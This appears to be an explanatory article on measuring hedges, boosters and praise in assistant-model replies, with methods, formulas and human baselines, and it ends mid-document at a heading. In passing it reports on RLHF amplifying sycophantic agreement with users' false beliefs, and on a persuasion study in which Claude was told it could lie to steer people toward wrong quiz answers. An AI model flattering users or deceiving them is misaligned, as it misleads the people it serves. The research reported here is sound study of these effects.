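# Measuring how assistant models use hedges, boosters and praise: register analysis of stance language

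## What stance markers are and what it means for them to drift

Stance language consists of the words and constructions writers use to show how sure they are of a claim, how they feel about it, or how highly they rate something. "The bridge may be unsafe", "the bridge is clearly unsafe" and "unfortunately, the bridge is unsafe" all concern the same fault but differ in stance. Linguists have counted such expressions in large collections of human text (corpora) since at least the 1980s. Assistant models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce them, at rates that differ from human rates and change with training and between releases.

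A stance marker is a single word or construction, such as a hedge, a booster or an expression of praise. A hedge ("might", "perhaps") lowers commitment to a claim. A booster ("clearly", "definitely") raises commitment or adds emphasis. Praise is a positive evaluation of the user or their effort or work. The usual measure is the marker rate, the number of markers per 1,000 words, which allows comparison between texts of different lengths.

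### Register and stance

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation or academic prose. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad analyse a register in three steps. They describe the situation, find the features that are frequent across many texts from it, and use the situation to explain why those features are frequent. For example, face-to-face conversation involves at least two people who talk directly to each other, often about their own lives, so "I", "you" and questions are common. Biber and Conrad reserve the word "style" for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period and don't serve the situation in this way.

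An assistant answers one person's request, often about that person's own work. Anyone writing in that situation would give some advice and encouragement and often use "you". Finding more praise in chatbot replies than in journal articles therefore shows a difference between two registers, and little about the model. A difference is evidence of the model's own tendencies only if it remains when the replies are compared with text written in matching situations.

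Biber and Finegan, in *Styles of stance in English* (1989), define stance as the expression, through vocabulary or grammar, of "attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment" about the content of a message. The definition combines certainty and evaluation, which are rather different. A model can hedge less and praise more at the same time, and a single total for "stance" would hide both changes.

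### Hyland's scheme and Biber's

Researchers mostly sort stance markers in one of two ways. The applied linguist Ken Hyland sorts them by what they do for the writer. For *Stance and engagement* (2005), he searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, 1.4 million words in all, for 320 candidate expressions, and checked whether each hit worked as a marker. He divides stance into four parts. Hedges such as "possible" and "might" withhold full commitment. Boosters such as "obviously" and "demonstrate" express certainty. Attitude markers such as "unfortunately", "prefer" and "remarkable" convey feeling or evaluation. Self-mention is the writer's use of "I", "we" or "my".

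Hyland keeps engagement, the ways a writer draws the reader in, as a separate category. It covers pronouns that address or include the reader, instructions ("consider", "note"), questions, asides, and appeals to shared knowledge. The boundary is less firm than it looks. Hyland's examples of appeals to shared knowledge include "of course", which Biber and Finegan classed among expressions of certainty, as Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra (2025) note in *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*

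Hedges were the most frequent marker in Hyland's articles, at 14.5 per 1,000 words against 5.8 for boosters. The hedge rate varied widely by discipline, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in mechanical engineering. A set of prompts that favours one subject could therefore change a model's hedge rate even if the model stayed the same. A high hedge rate also need not mean that the writer is in doubt, because hedges leave colleagues room to disagree, a social function that Hyland stresses.

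The linguist Douglas Biber starts from grammar. Biber (2004), in *Historical patterns for the grammatical marking of stance*, counts three types of structure:

- modal verbs and their relatives, such as "might", "must", "will" and "have to";
- stance adverbials, such as "obviously", "surprisingly" and "no doubt";
- complement clauses, in which one part of the sentence frames a claim made in the rest of it. In "it is clear that the test failed", the words "it is clear" give the assessment and the clause after "that" gives the claim. "We predict that", "seem to" and "the hope that" work in the same way.

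By this count, stance is more frequent in conversation than in news or academic prose. Modal verbs are very frequent in all of them and stance adverbials much rarer, so a study that searches only for words like "clearly" and "perhaps" will miss most of the grammatical marking of stance. (Biber's multidimensional analysis extends the counting to some 67 features and groups those that occur together.)

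Counts of form alone can show that two bodies of text differ. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra counted features from both schemes in 1.6 million words of research articles from eight disciplines. A clustering procedure that used only these frequencies, without considering meaning, separated the four hard sciences from the four soft ones. Interpreting such a difference takes further work, usually including reading some of the texts.

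### A reply of sixty words, marked up

The following reply is invented. The user has shown the assistant a business plan and asked whether it is ready.

> Great question. Your plan is clearly thoughtful, and I love the opening. The budget might be too low, though, and it is possible that the supplier will raise prices in spring. Perhaps you could ask for a second quote. Unfortunately, the timeline seems tight. I think a later launch would definitely help, and the rest of the plan is excellent.

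The reply has 60 words, so each marker adds 1,000 ÷ 60, or about 16.7, to a rate per 1,000 words. The last column gives the averages for research articles.

| Category | Markers in the reply | Count | Rate per 1,000 words | Articles in Hyland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | might, possible, perhaps, seems | 4 | 66.7 | 14.5 |
| Boosters | clearly, definitely | 2 | 33.3 | 5.8 |
| Attitude markers | great, thoughtful, love, unfortunately, excellent | 5 | 83.3 | 6.4 |
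| Self-mention | I, I | 2 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Engagement | your, you | 2 | 33.3 | 5.9 |

Four of the five attitude markers praise the user's question or plan, which gives a praise rate of 66.7 per 1,000 words. The rates are much higher than those in the articles, partly because the registers differ and partly because a 60-word sample is far too short to give a stable rate.

Two expressions in the reply are hard to classify. "Could" makes a suggestion here and expresses no doubt. "I think" sounds tentative to many readers, but a sociologist Hyland interviewed put "think" among the "tough minded" verbs that show where an author stands. The table counts neither expression as a hedge. Counting both would raise the hedge rate to 100.

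Biber's scheme gives a different set of stance markers for the same text. There are ten: four modals ("might", "will", "could", "would"), four stance adverbials ("clearly", "perhaps", "unfortunately", "definitely") and two complement clauses ("it is possible that" and "I think", with "that" omitted). "Seems tight" doesn't count because no clause follows "seems". The words of praise don't count either, because an adjective like "great" counts only where it governs a clause, as in "it is great that you asked". Anyone who wants to measure praise has to count it separately.

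The short, ready-made hedge list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "could" but not "possible". Searching the reply with that list also finds four hedges, but a different set of four.

### How training can turn a taste into a habit

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given half an abstract, for example, it writes more of the abstract. Its use of hedges and boosters depends on the mix of registers in the training text and on the register of the prompt.

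In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on requests paired with suitable answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. The sample answers have their own patterns of stance language. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words, treats instruction-tuning data as one source of bias in expressed certainty, alongside the pretraining text and the preference data.

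In preference training, a judge, either a person or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often the judge will pick one over the other. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this sequence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. An instruct model is one that has been through instruction tuning, and usually preference training as well.

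A judge's taste can be slight and still have a large effect, because this kind of optimization multiplies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the idealized case. The trained model's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the optimization. Their subject is agreement with users' false beliefs, but the result holds for any bounded feature of an answer, including the presence of a hedge. If a marker adds a constant amount d to the reward and nothing else differs, then:

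odds of the marker after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) provides a realistic size for the judge's taste. Participants saw pairs of abstracts matched for length, in which one abstract held more of the words that an instruct model overuses, such as "underscore". They chose that abstract 52.4% of the time, which makes d about 0.096 under the standard scoring rule. With d fixed at that value, a marker that starts in 20% of answers reaches about 22% at β = 1, 40% at β = 10 and 82% at β = 30. These values of β are only illustrative, and real training is messier. Under the formula, a marker that the starting model never uses stays at zero.

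Juzek and Ward studied content words. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) report evidence on hedges from a model that answers questions about images. In pairs labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on those pairs, the model's answers contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The 2.3 figure is an average per answer, so longer answers may account for part of the increase.

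Other judges favor answers without hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer had it. The two results need not conflict, because "appears to be" in a description of a picture is a different sort of hedge from an admission of ignorance. Preference training could raise one while lowering the other, and the overall hedge rate might then barely change.

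A habit can also spread beyond the context in which it was rewarded. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training examples and reinforce the tic. The loop is not specific to goblin metaphors, so it could also reinforce stance markers.

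### Three comparisons that "drift" can mean

A claim that a model's hedging "has drifted" is incomplete without a point of comparison. Suppose human writers use 12 hedges per 1,000 words on one set of tasks, a base model 14, its instruct model 20, and the next release of the instruct model 17. The new release hedges less than the previous one, but more than the base model and the human writers.

The human gap is the difference between a model and matched human text, here 20 − 12 = 8. It shows whether the model writes differently from people in the same situation. The training shift is the difference between the base model and its instruct model, or between two training stages, here 20 − 14 = 6. It shows whether training after pretraining changed the rate. In this example, the other 2 points of the human gap were there before assistant training began. Version drift is the difference between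 successive releases given the same prompts, here 17 − 20 = −3. It shows whether the product has changed. The newer release hedges less than its predecessor but still more than people do.

Juzek and Ward measured both a training shift and a human gap. They cut medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and instruct versions of a small Llama model from Meta continue each first half. The original second halves served as the human text. The adjective "nuanced" went from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the instruct model. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also significantly more frequent than in the human text. For those words, training moved the model away from human usage. The comparison does not show which part of the training caused the shift, since the instruct model went through instruction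 tuning, safety work and preference training. It also requires a public base model, which the makers of most leading assistants do not provide.

Measuring version drift requires only access to the releases. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight GPT versions the same paragraphs from computer science papers and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They counted sentences that restricted or questioned a claim without support in the source paragraph. In paragraphs that analyse results, the originals and GPT-4o's rewrites both had 0.04 such sentences per 100 words, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added such sentences. Version drift therefore depends on the prompt as well as on which releases are compared.

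### The other meaning of "stance drift"

Some researchers use "stance" for the position a text takes on an issue, and "stance drift" for a change in that position. In *Stance Drift* (October 2026), Liu, Bien and colleagues had a model write an argument from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In a separate call, the same model read the argument and identified its position. Across 112 debate topics, none of the nine models tested recovered the original position more than 70% of the time under default settings. Shapira and colleagues likewise use "stance" for the user's belief, because they study sycophancy as agreement with that belief.

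Position and stance markers can vary independently. "The fuel tax should clearly rise" and "the fuel tax should clearly not rise" take opposite positions with the same booster. "Perhaps the fuel tax should rise" takes the same side as the first sentence but replaces the booster with a hedge. Position and stance markers may still be related in some cases. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's most common error was to turn a moderate position into an extreme one on the same side. Extra boosters in the argument could produce that result, though the study did not count them. The unit of measurement usually shows which meaning of "stance" a paper uses. A scale from agreement to disagreement measures position, and a rate per 1,000 words measures stance markers.

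## Choose the markers and the way to count them

The best starting point for counting hedges and boosters is a fixed word list that the researcher has checked by hand. Counting praise requires a human or machine coder that considers context, because "excellent" can describe the user's essay or a restaurant. Grammatical taggers and emotion classifiers measure related but different things, and their output is easy to mistake for a hedge or praise rate.

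Precision and recall measure how well any of these instruments works. Precision is the share of its hits that are real markers, and recall is the share of real markers that it finds. Many studies combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect instrument.

### Fixed word lists

A word-list program counts every occurrence of the listed words and divides by the length of the text. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, did this for 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Their hedge list has 57 entries, sorted here by type:

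| Type | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs | might, may, could | 3 |
| Other verbs, in several forms each | seem, appear, suggest, indicate, tend, assume, suppose, believe, estimate | 25 |
| Adjectives | possible, probable, plausible, uncertain, unclear, suggestive | 6 |
| Adverbs of likelihood | perhaps, possibly, probably, likely, potentially, presumably, apparently, arguably | 8 |
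| Adverbs of degree or approximation | somewhat, quite, rather, fairly, relatively, roughly, approximately, around, largely, mostly, partly | 11 |
| Adverbs of frequency | usually, often, generally, typically | 4 |

Kosch and colleagues list 41 boosters, ranging from "clearly" and "undoubtedly" to "key", "major" and "shows". They count every listed word, whatever it does in the sentence, so they describe the result as the "availability" of stance markers, as opposed to their function. They also count modal verbs separately, and "may", "might", "could" and "must" appear on two lists, so adding the categories together would count those words twice.

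In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use only twelve hedge entries and seven boosters to analyse short explanations in which models judge personal disputes. They include "maybe", which the CHI list lacks, and omit "suggest" and "roughly". The difference suits the material, since "suggest" softens a finding in "the data suggest" but gives advice in "I suggest you apologise". They also tested "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", but rejected them after finding no hedges in 200 random occurrences. Two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable".

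Word lists cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can repeat the count exactly. Their errors are mostly of a few known kinds:

- "May" is a hedge in "this may fail" but gives permission in "you may leave early". Both studies ignore capital letters, so the month of May matches too.
- "Quite good" usually means fairly good, while "quite impossible" means completely impossible. The CHI list counts a hedge in each.
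- "Rather than" and "around the table" contain listed hedges but express no doubt.
- "Not clearly" expresses doubt, but a simple search finds the booster "clearly".
- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the hedge that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested on reward models, contains no word from either hedge list.

Even a word that seems unambiguous can have several uses. Ahmed (2026) read 8,242 lines of text containing stance adverbs and sorted them by meaning in *Revisiting Expressions of Stance in British English*. "Really" stressed a fact in one line ("this really is my last"), strengthened a feeling in another ("I really feel sorry") and merely intensified an adverb in a third ("really well").

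To handle negation, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's program ignores a marker if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" occurs among the three words before it. The rule correctly ignores "clearly" in "it is not clearly wrong", but wrongly counts it in "not by any means clearly wrong", where "not" is four words back. It also ignores a real booster in "No, this clearly breaks the rule". Checking more than three words would catch more negated markers but also wrongly exclude more real boosters.

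Whether to count markers inside quotations depends on the task. Kosch and colleagues count hedges there. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do too, because quotations were rare in the explanations they studied and had little effect. But an assistant that comments on a user's draft may quote it in every paragraph, and the user's boosters would then be counted as the model's. For such replies, removing quotations and any code before counting is safer.

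Hedge rates also depend on how words are counted. Kosch and colleagues count only strings that begin with a letter, which excludes numbers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva split the text at spaces, so "2025" counts as a word, and so would a free-standing dash at the start of a list item. A reply with 1,000 ordinary words, 20 of them hedges, and 100 numbers and dashes has a hedge rate of 20.0 per 1,000 words under the first rule and 18.2 under the second. If model replies contain more lists than the human texts, the second rule makes the models appear to hedge less. The two studies also use different bases, 10,000 words and 100 words, so their rates need converting before they can be compared.

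The list of markers has to stay the same for every corpus in a comparison. Ahmed reports that attitudinal adverbs in British academic prose fell from 36 to 8.7 per million words between corpora from 1994 and 2014. Ahmed traces the drop to "unfortunately", which was in the 1994 sample of adverbs but apparently not in the 2014 one. The word was still the second most frequent attitudinal adverb in the 2014 academic prose, so most of the reported decline seems to come from the choice of which adverbs to count.

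### Taggers for Biber features

A grammatical tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and some programs also work out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Other software then uses these labels to count constructions. Andrea Nini's Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT) and pseudobibeR, a package for the statistics language R, are free programs that produce Biber features this way.

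Tagging avoids some of the errors of a word list. For example, it can separate the verb "may" from the month, but it can't separate permission from possibility, because "may" is a modal verb in both. Tagging also covers many features that no stance list includes, such as passives and nominalizations, which are necessary for a multidimensional analysis.

The "hedges" feature in pseudobibeR leaves out many kinds of hedging. The CRAN manual, *Package {pseudobibeR}*, gives "at about", "something like" and "almost" as examples, and puts "slightly" in a separate class of downtoners. *Aggregate Counts of Linguistic Features*, an overview of the package, lists possibility modals as another feature and "seem" and "appear" as a third. A researcher who reported the hedges column as "the hedge rate" would miss most of what Kosch and colleagues count.

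Biber's 1988 feature set also has amplifiers ("absolutely", "extremely") and emphatics, which are close to boosters. It has no feature for praise. The program counts "excellent" in "your plan is excellent" as a predicative adjective, like "big" in the manual's example "The horse is big". A model could therefore praise every user and still have a Biber profile close to that of human writers.

The software is free, but tagging takes longer than searching for words and adds errors. According to CRAN, irregular spelling and punctuation are likely to make the counts unreliable. Human chat messages probably contain more of both than model replies do, so the tagger would probably make more mistakes on the human messages.

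### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and assigns labels to new text. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) provides a widely used set of examples, 58,000 Reddit comments that 82 raters labelled with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Each comment was 3 to 30 words long, counting punctuation marks as words. Raters who weren't certain that a comment expressed any emotion had to choose "neutral". A classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached an average F1 of 0.46 on these labels. More recent work has raised this score only modestly, to 0.54 in *Emo Pillars* (2025).

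Two of the labels, "approval" and "admiration", look like ready-made measures of praise. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, a set of slides on academic writing by humans and models, give two sentences that show what a GoEmotions classifier responds to. A human author wrote that, "in the chaparral at least", low temperatures "usually" lead to gradual freezing and thawing. GPT-4o wrote of "a necessary shift that can significantly strengthen our collective resolve". The word lists from the two studies above give different results again:

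| Instrument | Human sentence | GPT-4o sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions classifier | 97% neutral | 99% approval |
| CHI word lists | 1 hedge ("usually") | 1 booster ("significantly") |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's lists | no markers | no markers |

The instruments give different results because they measure different things. GoEmotions has no label for certainty, so a hedged sentence and a flat statement of fact can both be labelled neutral. A fall in neutral sentences is therefore not evidence of less hedging. The approval in the second sentence does not count as praise here, because it concerns an approach to a problem and not the user or the user's work.

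The 99% is the classifier's probability that the label applies, not a measure of how strong the approval is. Mansfield and colleagues show two sentences that the classifier labelled "approval": a human one in which mobility "may, in turn, have a positive impact" on collaboration, and a much more emphatic one by GPT-4o.

A classifier trained on the marker itself can do better. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2022), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, looked for hedges in maths tutoring sessions between teenagers. Hand-written rules reached an F1 of 0.68 and BERT 0.71. The best system, at 0.79, combined the output of the rules with word counts and other features in a set of decision trees. Adding "would" to the rules made them worse, probably because its meaning depends so much on context. The main drawback of this approach is the labelling, which in this study covered more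 than 23,000 clauses. A classifier trained on teenagers' maths lessons also may not work on chatbot replies.

### Language models as coders

A researcher can also give a language model a definition, some examples and a text, and ask it to list the markers. This is the most flexible automatic method because the model can use context to separate permission from doubt, recognise a hedge that contains no listed word, and check whether a compliment is about the user. This makes it the obvious candidate for measuring praise.

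A language model's mistakes are harder to foresee than those of a word list. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on transcripts of people retelling a cartoon. With three worked examples in the prompt, 61% of the words it listed as hedges were hedges according to the human coders. For BERT, trained on the same kind of transcript, the figure was 88%. In a sample of 66 of GPT-4o's false hits, 37 were hesitations such as "uh", which the coding scheme excluded. GPT-4o is now an old model and current ones may do much better, but they have to be tested on the texts being studied.

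A coding model can also treat hedged text differently from direct text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini to sort free-form advice by whom it blamed. The model labeled 40% of the replies "no verdict", while the human coders gave that label to 15% to 19%. They suggest that the model mistook hedged or advice-giving replies for refusals to judge. This kind of error is especially awkward in a study of hedging, because its size depends on how much the replies hedge.

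Coding with a model incurs a fee for each text and makes results somewhat harder to repeat, since the same prompt can produce different answers and providers retire old models. A study of version drift should use the same coding model and prompt for every release. Otherwise, a change in the coder could be mistaken for a change in the model under study. The coder should preferably come from a different family than that model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept Gemini 2.5 Flash off their panel of judges because it had rewritten the dilemmas, and models tend to favour their own text.

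### Check the instrument by hand

Whatever the instrument, people have to label a sample of the texts and compare their labels with its output. To estimate precision, they can read a random selection of its hits. To estimate recall, they have to read whole passages and mark every hedge without seeing the hits, because a sample of hits contains none of the hedges the instrument missed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could learn from the 200 occurrences they read that "reasonable" was a poor hedge entry, but not which hedges the list lacked.

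At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far they agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When nearly all the answers are the same, kappa can be low even though the raters almost always agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two raters check whether 100 rewritten dilemmas changed the intended feature. One said yes to all of them and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time. Chance agreement, given how often each said yes, is 1.00 × 0.98 = 0.98, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.98) ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 0. The same can happen with praise if almost every reply contains some, or almost none does. Reporting the raw agreement and each rater's share of yes answers along with kappa lets readers see why kappa is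 low.

Human labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. Paige and colleagues report a kappa of 0.985 between two coders, but when they examined 100 disagreements between BERT and the human labels, 34 were human mistakes. Many of these were missed uses of "like", "just" or phrases such as "and stuff". Cases where the instrument and the coders disagree are worth rereading before the human labels are treated as final.

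Overall scores can hide poor performance on rare markers. In the tutoring sessions that Raphalen and colleagues studied, more than 90% of the clauses had no hedge. Including those clauses in the average raised the F1 of their rules from 0.68 to 0.95, although the rules were no better at finding hedges.

### When errors bias the rate

Suppose a text has 20 true hedges per 1,000 words, and a list has 80% precision and 60% recall. The list finds 60% of the 20, which is 12. These make up 80% of its hits, so it reports 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 hedges per 1,000 words. In general:

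reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

The rate measured with the list is three quarters of the true rate. The same formula shows how other instruments' scores translate into a total. The GoEmotions figures below come from a retrained BERT classifier in *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024), and the hedge figures come from Paige and colleagues.

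| Instrument | Target | Precision | Recall | Reported ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | Hedges | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | Hedges | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, without those examples | Hedges | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| BERT, trained on GoEmotions | Admiration | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| BERT, trained on GoEmotions | Approval | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.2 |

The last row shows why checking totals alone is not enough. The classifier overcounts approval by only about a quarter, but two thirds of its "approval" labels are wrong. Its false hits happen to offset the cases it misses, and they might not on another kind of text.

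Comparing two corpora can cancel part of the bias. The invented rates below use the same list, which has 80% precision and 60% recall on the human text in every case.

| Situation | Human text: true → reported | Model text: true → reported |
|---|---|---|
| Same precision and recall on both | 10 → 7.5 | 20 → 15 |
| 90% precision and 90% recall on the model text | 20 → 15 | 20 → 20 |
| 80% precision and 80% recall on the model text | 20 → 15 | 15 → 15 |

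In the first row, the model hedges twice as often as the human writers. The reported rates preserve that ratio, but the difference shrinks from 10 to 7.5. Bias cancels from a ratio if recall divided by precision is the same for both corpora, but a difference needs correcting even then. In the second row, the model and the human writers hedge equally often, but counting with the list gives a gap of 5. This could happen if the model mostly uses stock hedges such as "might" and people use more phrases that aren't on the list. In the third row, a similar imbalance hides a real gap.

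The same counting rule can produce different amounts of error in the two corpora. Kosch and colleagues assume that the error stays constant for two of their measures, nominalizations and passives, because they use identical rules for all 44 years of papers. Their data cleaning shows why this is risky. Publishers' notices and other repeated text made up 3.81% of the words in 1985 and 0.26% in 2019. Before they removed it, this text produced an apparent decline in stock phrasing that was not in the papers themselves.

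Researchers can correct for this by estimating precision and recall separately for the human and model texts, then multiplying each reported rate by precision ÷ recall. For the list above, 15 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 20, which is the true rate. The accuracy of the correction is limited by the hand-labelled sample. At 20 hedges per 1,000 words, a coder has to read about 5,000 words to find 100 hedges. If the list catches 60 of them, the 95% margin of error on recall is about 10 percentage points either way, and wider if the hedges cluster in a few texts. With recall between 50% and 70%, the corrected rate lies between 17 and 24, so a sample of that size could not establish a gap of two or three hedges per 1,000 words.

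## Build a human baseline that can be compared with assistant text

A fair baseline consists of texts that people wrote in the situation the assistant was in. Suppose an assistant uses 10 hedges per 1,000 words when it comments on students' drafts, newspaper editorials have 5, and tutors who comment on the same drafts use 12. Next to the editorials, the assistant seems to hedge twice as much as people do, yet it hedges less than the tutors. The raw difference has two parts:

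(assistant − editorials) = (assistant − tutors) + (tutors − editorials)

5 = −2 + 7

The −2 is the human gap, and the 7 is the difference between the two registers.

Researchers have three main ways of bringing the human texts closer to the assistant's situation:

| Design | The same on both sides | What can still differ | Can base models take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a human text | Topic, genre, opening | The human opening steers the model | Yes |
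| Answer the same request | Topic, purpose | Length, the human writer's role | Rarely |
| Hold the same conversation | Task, medium, type of partner | Instructions, later turns | Rarely |

### Continue a human text

Juzek and Ward used this design to have models continue halved medical abstracts. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) applies it to BE21, a corpus of 500 British English texts in many genres. The first 500 words of each text, counting punctuation, are the prompt, and the remaining 1,500 or so are the human reference. The resulting corpus, AI-Brown, contains continuations by models from davinci-002, an early base model, to GPT-4.5. AI-Koditex applies the same method to 676 Czech texts. Reinhart and colleagues also used this design for HAP-E, the Human-AI Parallel English corpus, and for its companion CAP, which draws on the Corpus of Contemporary American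 English.

Every model continues the same openings, so a difference in subject matter can't explain a difference in hedging. However, in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object that the opening already contains the patterns of the register, and the model only has to continue them. An author's habits carry over in the same way, since an opening full of "perhaps" makes another "perhaps" more likely. Continuations therefore probably understate how much the replies that users normally see differ from human writing.

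Base models can produce continuations, so this design is useful for measuring how training shifts a model's language. But the base and instruct models may not get the same prompt. Milička and colleagues gave base models only the opening of each text. Instruct models tended to analyse or summarise the opening, so the researchers also gave them a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to continue "in the same manner and style". AI-Brown includes the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B, but any difference between them combines the effect of training with the effect of that instruction.

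### Answer the same request

A model can also work from a description of the task, without seeing the human text. Nieth and colleagues did this for five registers. For creative writing, the human texts are stories that members of an online forum wrote in response to prompts. The model received the same prompts and was told it was a member of the forum. For the other registers, the prompts gave the title or headlines of how-to articles, a one-sentence summary of BBC news stories, the abstracts of research papers, and details of the speakers and topics in spoken conversations.

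Here the model's stance language comes from its training and the prompt, with no human opening to imitate. This is closer to how people use assistants, and the how-to articles resemble a common kind of reply. Base models are a poor fit because they often don't follow instructions, and Nieth and colleagues left them out. Nieth and colleagues also ran versions with up to three human texts on other topics as examples. Those versions test whether a model can imitate a register it has been shown, so a study of its default register should leave the examples out.

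A teacher, a friend and an anonymous volunteer would probably praise the same draft at different rates, and none of them is a neutral standard for human writing. Researchers should therefore state which role their baseline represents, so that readers can assess a specific claim, such as "the model praises more than volunteers on a critique forum", rather than a vague comparison with "people".

### Hold the same conversation

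The closest match comes from giving people and models the same task in live conversation. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States for a quiz of two-answer questions. Some took the quiz while chatting with a randomly assigned adviser, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Human and model advisers had the same questions, private information and time limit of a few minutes, and the most persuasive human advisers earned a bonus.

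Human advisers used hedges about 40% more often than Claude and DeepSeek v3 did. The researchers tested DeepSeek in a follow-up study that had no human advisers, so they compared it with the advisers from the first study. Only the Claude comparison is therefore based on random assignment.

The paper also reports densities for two kinds of intensifier. What it calls boosters are words for a high degree, such as "deeply" and "very", and maximizers are words for the extreme, such as "completely". Its statistical models give the difference between Claude and the human advisers. If they use the same scale as the paper's chart of densities, which is per 100 words, the differences per 1,000 words are:

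| Marker | Claude minus human advisers |
|---|---|
| Hedges | −6.0 |
| Boosters, as the paper defines them | −4.6 |
| Maximizers | +1.5 |

If the 40% figure also held for Claude alone, a difference of 6.0 would mean roughly 21 hedges per 1,000 words for the human advisers and 15 for Claude. But Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat and the human advisers only 14. At those rates, a quiz taker would see about one hedge per chat from Claude and one in every three or four chats from a person. Hedges per word is therefore the right measure if the study is about style, and hedges per chat if it is about what the user sees.

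The booster result is weak evidence about certainty. The booster list has 15 entries, including "so", "right", "too" and "well", and Schoenegger and colleagues consider it less reliable than the others. In a sample chat about the painter Edvard Munch, Claude writes "right its one of the most recognizable paintings ever", where "right" counts as a booster although it only signals agreement. Claude also writes "definitely" twice in that chat, but the word is on neither the booster list nor the maximizer list. Counting such words might well reverse the result.

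The hedge result is firmer, but the system prompt may explain part of it. Claude's instructions were to be very concise and casual, adapt to the partner's tone and not waste time on disclaimers. They also allowed it to lie. A model with those instructions may hedge less than it would in ordinary use. The finding is good evidence about models acting as persuaders, but weaker evidence about assistants in general.

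Live conversations also diverge, because different first messages from the adviser draw different replies, and by the third turn the human and model conversations may be about different things. An easier method is to take a real conversation between people, stop it before one reply, and have the model write that reply. The human and model replies then share a history, though the earlier human turns can influence the model's writing, just as the opening of a text does when the model continues it.

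### Praise needs a user

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the corpora contain essays, articles, stories and continuations, which have no user to praise. A model that praises no one when it continues a news report may still praise every draft a student shows it. The persuasion study does give the adviser a partner, but the partner brings no work to evaluate, and the researchers did not count praise.

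A baseline for praise has to come from people responding to someone else's work. Teachers' comments on drafts, replies on writing-critique forums and tutoring sessions all qualify. Peer reviews of research papers are less suitable because their praise also helps advise an editor on whether to publish. Where no such texts exist for the task, researchers can pay people to answer the same requests the model gets. This is expensive, but it lets researchers choose the role the writers take and supervise the writing.

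### Settings that change the rate

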